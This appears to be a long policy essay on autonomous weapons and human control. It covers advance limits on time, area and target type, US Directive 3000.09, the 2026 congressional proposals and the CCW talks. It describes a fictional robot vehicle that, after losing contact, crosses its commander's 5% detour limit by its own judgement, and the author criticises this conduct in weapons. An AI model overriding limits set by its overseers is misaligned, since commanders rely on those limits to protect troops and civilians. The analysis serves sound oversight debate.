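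The directive would describe the system's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather that suit it, and the missions it may carry out. It would also set out the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the legal obligations, who is responsible for which functions, and what the system must record for later review.

Most of the work would come before anyone signed it. The commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would slow down the simulation of a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds until they could follow each step, and speed up the simulation of a long undersea patrol until they could pay attention to it. Devitt's approach tackles the shortage of time and the boredom that undermine live supervision. It also gives investigators a record of what the commander knew and authorised.

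Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that care directives in medicine have failed to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few conversations about future care are detailed enough to cover what eventually happens. She replies that people can limit a machine to a small set of functions, and that it won't revise what was agreed. Limiting the machine's functions does make planning easier. But a patient who changes their mind may be responding sensibly to new facts, and a machine that can't adjust to new facts will carry out an outdated plan.

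The analogy is also weak because a patient decides what may happen to their own body, whereas a commander's directive puts other people at risk without their agreement. Devitt notes that commanders risk legal blame and lasting guilt. This gives them a reason to take care, but the people in the target area still have no say.

She also leaves the specific prohibitions and operational limits to others. An army could fill in every part of a directive and still authorise a search that lasts too long and covers too large an area.

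### Stating the aim and leaving the method open

Devitt expects orders to machines to be more detailed than orders to people, with many options and decision paths written out. Hepworth and colleagues, who want to extend mission command to machines, would leave the method to the machine.

The main example is a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to favour concealment over speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the purpose is to save the soldier. The commander approves once contact returns.

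This is a sensible choice for an ambulance, but the same behaviour would be alarming in a weapon, because the limit stopped applying just as the link failed. A munition that kept searching after 30 minutes because it had nearly found a tank would also be serving its commander's purpose, but the commander had relied on the time limit when releasing it, perhaps because friendly troops were due to enter the square in the 31st minute.

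An order could separate preferences, which a machine may trade against one another, from limits it must never cross. Hepworth and colleagues want machines to act within set bounds, but they don't explain how the vehicle in their story would identify which bounds were absolute. For weapons, a separate, simpler program could enforce the limits on time and area, so that the software pursuing the aim cannot relax them.

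It is also unclear how well a machine can interpret an order. In a 2020 assessment, Robert Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether machines could share understanding with a commander, follow the commander's intent, carry out mission orders and show disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to "yes", two of them with qualifications. They base this partly on recent progress in AI and partly on the vehicle story, which illustrates what they hope for but can't show that it works. They acknowledge that researchers have neither defined nor measured a machine's understanding in such a team.

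Current language models can now read an order in ordinary English and answer questions about it, but the commander still needs to know whether the machine would weigh the aim against the limits as the commander would. In the story, the vehicle repeats the mission back, which confirms that it received the order. A better check would be to ask what it would do in twenty situations that the order doesn't mention, then run the same situations in simulation to see whether it does what it said.

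Devitt prefers to write everything out, but she also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Ten yes-or-no conditions for an attack can combine in 1,024 ways, far more than a commander can rehearse. With a default rule, such as "do not attack unless all ten are met", the commander doesn't need to rehearse most of these combinations. This default suits attacks because wrongly holding back is often safer than wrongly attacking. But Devitt asks what an autonomous vessel should do if it passes a stranded boat full of people, who could die if it did nothing by default.

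### Older facts and unfamiliar conditions

Any decision made in advance rests on older facts. In the worked example, suppose the surveillance picture is 20 minutes old at release and the munition needs 15 minutes to reach the square. By the end of the 30-minute search, the picture is 65 minutes old. A limit on the search time alone doesn't account for the first 35 of those minutes. If the commander instead limits the age of the information used in any attack to 45 minutes, the search has to end after ten minutes.

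Wood replies that every weapon acts on a past decision, and that the situation can change even while a bullet is in flight. That is true, but the length of the delay matters. A civilian has about a second to step in front of a rifle bullet, while an hour is long enough for a convoy of refugees to arrive. Wood accepts that precautions need to increase with the time and distance between release and strike.

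Software trained on data raises a different problem, since it can behave in ways its testers didn't expect. Wood rules out weapons that go on learning after release, because the software would have changed between the commander's authorisation and the attack. Boulanin and colleagues also doubt that anyone could be reasonably certain how such a weapon would behave. Freezing the software before release prevents these changes, but the system can still fail in snow, or against camouflage that its training images didn't include.

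Limits on time, area and number of attacks still work when the recognition software fails, provided that separate equipment enforces them. A limit on target type fails when the software does, because "attack only tanks" means in practice "attack whatever the software classifies as a tank". A commander who relies heavily on this limit is therefore relying heavily on the software.

More sensors can help, but only if they measure different things. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can distinguish a tank from a car, but all three sensors would misidentify a bulldozer as a tank because bulldozers are also large, loud and heavy. He suggests adding a camera, keeping the weapon away from farmland and building sites, or using it at night when farmers are at home. The commander also has to know when a sensor stops being useful. On soft ground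 a tank may cause hardly any vibration, so a weapon that attacks only when all its sensors detect a tank would fail to attack real ones until someone switched off the vibration sensor.

Limits on what a weapon may attack also do not prevent accidents on the way to the target, such as the Zaporizhzhia drone's collision with a block of flats. The limits would have needed to cover the drone's route too.

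### Matching limits to failures

Short durations and small areas are most useful when a link may fail, because they limit how much the situation can change from what the commander last knew. Boulanin and colleagues advise planners to assume that an enemy may jam the link and to set tighter limits on targets and stopping conditions. But they don't think limits can always make up for lost supervision. A person can surrender or be wounded at any moment, so they expect weapons aimed at people to need live human control in all circumstances. They think live control may be unnecessary for weapons aimed at objects in a few narrow cases, such as military equipment in a place with no civilians. On that view, a commander should not release an anti-personnel weapon if jamming rules out supervising it.

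Time limits do little when a system acts too fast for people to intervene, because the wrong attack may happen in the first second. A narrow target profile helps more. For example, an object skimming the waves towards a warship at 900 metres per second is very unlikely to be an airliner. The profile the Tornado matched in 2003 was much broader. Restricting it to missiles Iraq was thought to have might have excluded the jet, but it might also have missed a weapon nobody knew Iraq had. Keeping friendly and civilian aircraft out of the area protects them even when the profile is wrong.

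Limits can also relieve an operator who is supervising too many machines. If only one drone at a time may enter the target area with its weapon armed, the operator never has to judge two attacks at once, though the other drones have to wait.

None of these limits ensures that the targets on a long approved list are valid. The strike on the school in Minab already had a fixed place, a chosen time and a known number of missiles. Tighter limits on area or duration would not have corrected the outdated record it was based on.

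Wood treats this kind of approval as a separate problem. He argues that someone who releases an autonomous weapon has to think about the targets and bystanders first, while someone who approves a computer's recommendations starts from the computer's answer and may simply defer to it. Boulanin and colleagues go further, saying that a system whose operators only rubber-stamp its choices could in effect be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

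Setting limits in advance can also amount to approving a machine's recommendations. If software recommends the area, the time and the target type, and a tired officer accepts all three, the officer has deferred to the machine before release instead of during the attack. To help with bulk approvals, an advance limit has to apply to the evidence. For example, an army could forbid strikes on any building that nobody has checked against a recent image, however many targets are waiting.

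## What military policy and international talks require

Governments' rules on autonomous weapons mostly require human judgement without specifying when a person must exercise it. A commander may therefore comply by setting limits before launch, even if nobody can stop the weapon afterwards.

### What Directive 3000.09 permits

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, governs how the military develops and uses weapons with autonomous functions. Designers must build these weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or set a minimum time for a decision.

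The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the office that rewrote the directive, explains that the office left the phrase out on purpose. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagines a pilot firing an air-to-air missile where communications are jammed. A commander has authorised the use of force and the pilot has chosen to launch, but the missile's software then finds a target and nobody can overrule its choice. In his view, the two human decisions supply the judgement that the directive requires. He considers an autonomous tank a harder case, because it could meet a much wider variety of situations and targets.

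Horowitz is right about the directive's text, but officials still promise more than it requires. In 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV. The targeting doctrine Bloomberg was asking about anticipates that US forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems". The official was describing a practice, which the Pentagon could change without amending the directive.

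The 2012 version of the directive explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves when their communications link fails. The 2023 version has no separate rule for this, but its definitions lead to much the same result. A drone that can search for new targets when jammed counts as autonomous, even if it rarely does so. The armed forces may still build such a drone with senior approval.

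Another clause requires both kinds of weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If a weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. A weapon out of contact can only end the engagement. But a munition that loses contact ten minutes into an authorised 30-minute search is still within its limits, so the clause doesn't require it to stop.

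The Pentagon's directive counts jamming as a possible cause of "failure" and requires designers to minimise failures, but it does not require them to reach the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The Pentagon therefore accepts some risk of unintended attacks so that a weapon can still work under jamming.

An operator may select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is too general to count as a group. Homing missiles that find their target after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker finds only the selected targets. A seeker can still find something else, as the Patriot interceptor's did in Hawley's account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing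 them.

### Which weapons escape senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before they are fielded. The reviewers check, among other things, that testing covers an enemy's likely countermeasures and that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

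One exemption covers defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". To qualify, a weapon must have an operator supervising it, select only equipment as targets, and defend a base or platform with people on it. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with no condition about urgency or saturation. The table classifies some examples by the wording of these clauses, and its classifications are not Pentagon rulings.

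| Weapon | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that steers itself onto a vehicle its operator marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The same drone, if it may search for other vehicles when jammed | Autonomous | Yes |
| Munition that searches a square for any tank | Autonomous | Yes |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against eight missiles | Autonomous | No |
| The same gun, if it may select people as targets | Autonomous | Yes |
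| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed boat against one slow drone | Autonomous | No |

An exempt weapon skips only the senior review. It still needs testing, a legal review, trained operators and a design that allows human judgement.

The word "supervised" is hard to apply to the fastest defences. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets people end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, which nobody can do when a rocket arrives in a third of a second. For such weapons, the definition makes sense only if it covers a series of engagements, where a crew may be too late to stop the first wrong shot but can prevent the next. The first shot at the Tornado killed both men aboard. A Patriot battery guarding a base would probably qualify for the exemption today.

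The directive does little to prevent operator overload. It requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the weapon's status and clear controls for switching functions on and off, but it doesn't limit how many weapons one person may supervise. It also doesn't cover systems that are not weapons, which probably leaves out software like Maven when it only recommends targets. An officer could approve a target every 20 seconds without breaching the directive, though doing so might breach the law of armed conflict.

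### The rewrite and the proposals in Congress

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes officials hurrying to meet the 3 September deadline. The Pentagon had not released a new text by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), and none was publicly available in early December. A revised version may still exist, since the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it.

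Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, objected to the deadline a week after the memorandum. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked six questions:

1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including from targets that AI recommends?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether enemies would use accidents to cost the United States its access to allied territory?
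3. How will it adopt the weapons quickly and still stop enemies from manipulating them into causing such accidents?
4. What protects civilians in the countries that host US forces?
5. Has it told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory?
6. Who is responsible for limiting civilian harm from these systems?

His argument about access should matter even to officials who care mainly about military strength. If one accident could make an ally close a base, an enemy who can't destroy the base has a reason to provoke the accident. If the Pentagon had tested a weapon only against honest mistakes, it would have little protection against this tactic.

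Congress has considered writing some of the rules into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a framework that the Senate Armed Services Committee added to its draft of the annual defence bill in June. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but also lists what a system must have:

- supervision by human operators and a way for them to intervene or end an engagement
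- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of how the system selected its targets.

The draft would also put the existing review process into law, create a database of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It covers more than the directive, but its wording does not settle whether operators must still be able to intervene when the link is lost. If they must, Horowitz's missile would be illegal. If the control has to work only while the link does, the missile might be allowed as long as it carries a radio, even one that everyone expects the enemy to jam.

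The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its framework is not meant to stop autonomous weapons. Enforcement may be a weak point because the framework relies on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to update the directive but leave it more discretion. The bill was apparently still unfinished in early December, when Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the bill's support for a new autonomous warfare command was in doubt.

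### British and Chinese policy

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This can mean setting a weapon's limits beforehand. The policy accepts that live supervision may sometimes be an unnecessary constraint, and gives the example of a ship that must fire at hypersonic weapons faster than a person could react. Like the US directive, it lets the amount of supervision depend on the task.

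China took a different approach in a working paper for the Geneva talks the same year. It proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and described them by five features: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any point in the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Acceptable weapons would remain under human control, and people could suspend them at any time.

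A munition that has no radio and attacks only tanks fits neither China's "acceptable" category nor its "unacceptable" one. It isn't acceptable because nobody can suspend it, but it lacks two of the five features of an unacceptable weapon, since it doesn't kill indiscriminately or keep learning. If a weapon needs all five features to be unacceptable, China's ban would cover very few weapons that an army would want to build.

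At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, both governments welcomed the experts' report and hoped for a next step that all states could accept, but neither mentioned human control, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### The duty to cancel an attack

The law of armed conflict already applies to these weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises it as requiring attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. To judge proportionality, an attacker weighs the expected civilian harm against the expected military advantage, so the same expected harm might be lawful in an attack on a headquarters but unlawful in an attack on a single lorry.

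Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires precautions even after a commander decides to attack. The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers this duty binding on all states under customary international law.

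The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers but returns to carrying civilians before the strike. An operator who sees families boarding on live video must cancel the attack. If the link is down, the change doesn't become apparent to anyone who could act on it, and a lawyer could conclude that the duty to cancel never arose.

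Article 57 also requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and methods. Without this requirement, that reading would let an army avoid the duty by buying weapons that can't receive orders. A commander who expects the facts to change should therefore prefer a weapon that can be recalled, shorten the search, or choose a target whose status is unlikely to change. But this isn't a general requirement for a communications link. If the enemy jams every frequency and the target is important enough, a commander may be able to argue that nothing else was feasible.

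Lack of time has a similar effect. If a missile cannot change course in its last ten seconds, nobody can divert it to spare a family that arrives five seconds before impact. The attacker can account for that possibility only when choosing when and where to strike.

The duty to cancel a strike continues after approval, and long target lists make it hard to meet. Suppose an army strikes 1,000 targets in a day at an even rate, each four hours after approval. About 167 approved targets are then waiting at any moment. Someone has to notice if the status of one of them changes, and officers who spend the whole shift approving new targets can't do that.

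### The September text

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired a group of government experts that worked on the elements of a possible agreement from 2024 to 2026. In 2025 he asked delegates whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can exercise control beforehand, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

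The draft that the experts took into their last session allowed for a good deal of control beforehand. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists the main parts of its paragraph on human control:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command
- restrictions on the type of target, time, space, scale and number of engagements
- assurance that only a human can change the targets and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

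Most of these could apply to a weapon out of contact. The third would have excluded an armed version of Hepworth and colleagues' robot ambulance, which relaxed its own limit when its message didn't get through. The fourth is ambiguous because it might accept a timer that destroys the weapon as a way to neutralise it, or it might require an operator who can neutralise it at will.

*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on 4 September, the final day of the talks, that the two countries' objections had put agreement at risk. Delegates stopped the official clock and adopted a weaker text that night. IANS, citing a Washington Post investigation, reported that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets that AI had selected.

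Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms that the two countries weakened the text but doesn't mention that requirement. The cuts it lists include ethical considerations and references to design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Austria also complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. There is therefore good evidence that late pressure weakened the text, but the report about human review comes from one newspaper.

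The loss of predictability and reliability matters most for weapons that nobody can supervise after release. The loss was partial, though. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the agreed measures are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

The final text also affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, but governments interpret this differently. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control", and that it allows autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised, but Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control.

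In den Bosch clarified for the record that the group's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. This would make the rules harder to avoid. A drone with a working search mode would count as autonomous even if its army planned to use it only against targets that operators had marked. The US exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, by contrast, depends on how the armed forces intend the weapon to function.

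### Why states disagree about binding rules

The CCW's members met again in November to decide what to do with the text. By September, 76 states had called for negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's members, a majority. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

Early on 21 November, the conference agreed to a two-year process to produce an international instrument, though the decision does not require any government to change its weapons. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate". The experts will also recommend whether the result should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief said this left a treaty possible, while the ICRC regretted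 a missed opportunity.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want rules in place before armies come to depend on them. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups warn of indiscriminate attacks, biased software and a lack of accountability for unlawful deaths. Austria adds that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way.

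Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law is enough, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Türkiye also opposes using the experts' work as the basis for a binding treaty. Horowitz explains that the US government has long rejected the phrase "meaningful human control" because it suggests a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons lack. He also expects US forces to need autonomous weapons in the Pacific, where they may lack reliable communications.

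The American objection is persuasive against a rule that requires live control of every attack, because such a rule would ban many missiles already in service. It is less persuasive against the ICRC's proposal, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Phalanx could still shoot down missiles, and a Harpy could still attack an air-defence radar without a communications link, if its use met the other rules.

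A specific rule can settle questions that existing law leaves open, although Russia argues that existing law is enough. The law already protects the bus once it returns to civilian use, but a designer can't tell from it whether a weapon without a radio may attack buses at all. The ICRC's rule would forbid such attacks. Its military disadvantage is that an army could not send an autonomous weapon after civilian lorries that the enemy was using to carry ammunition. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the experts dropped it before their last session.

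Because the CCW works by consensus, the United States or Russia can block a binding text there. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which neither country has joined. Russia calls any move to another forum counterproductive. A separate treaty could set stricter rules, but it would probably not bind the United States and Russia, which did the most to weaken the September text.
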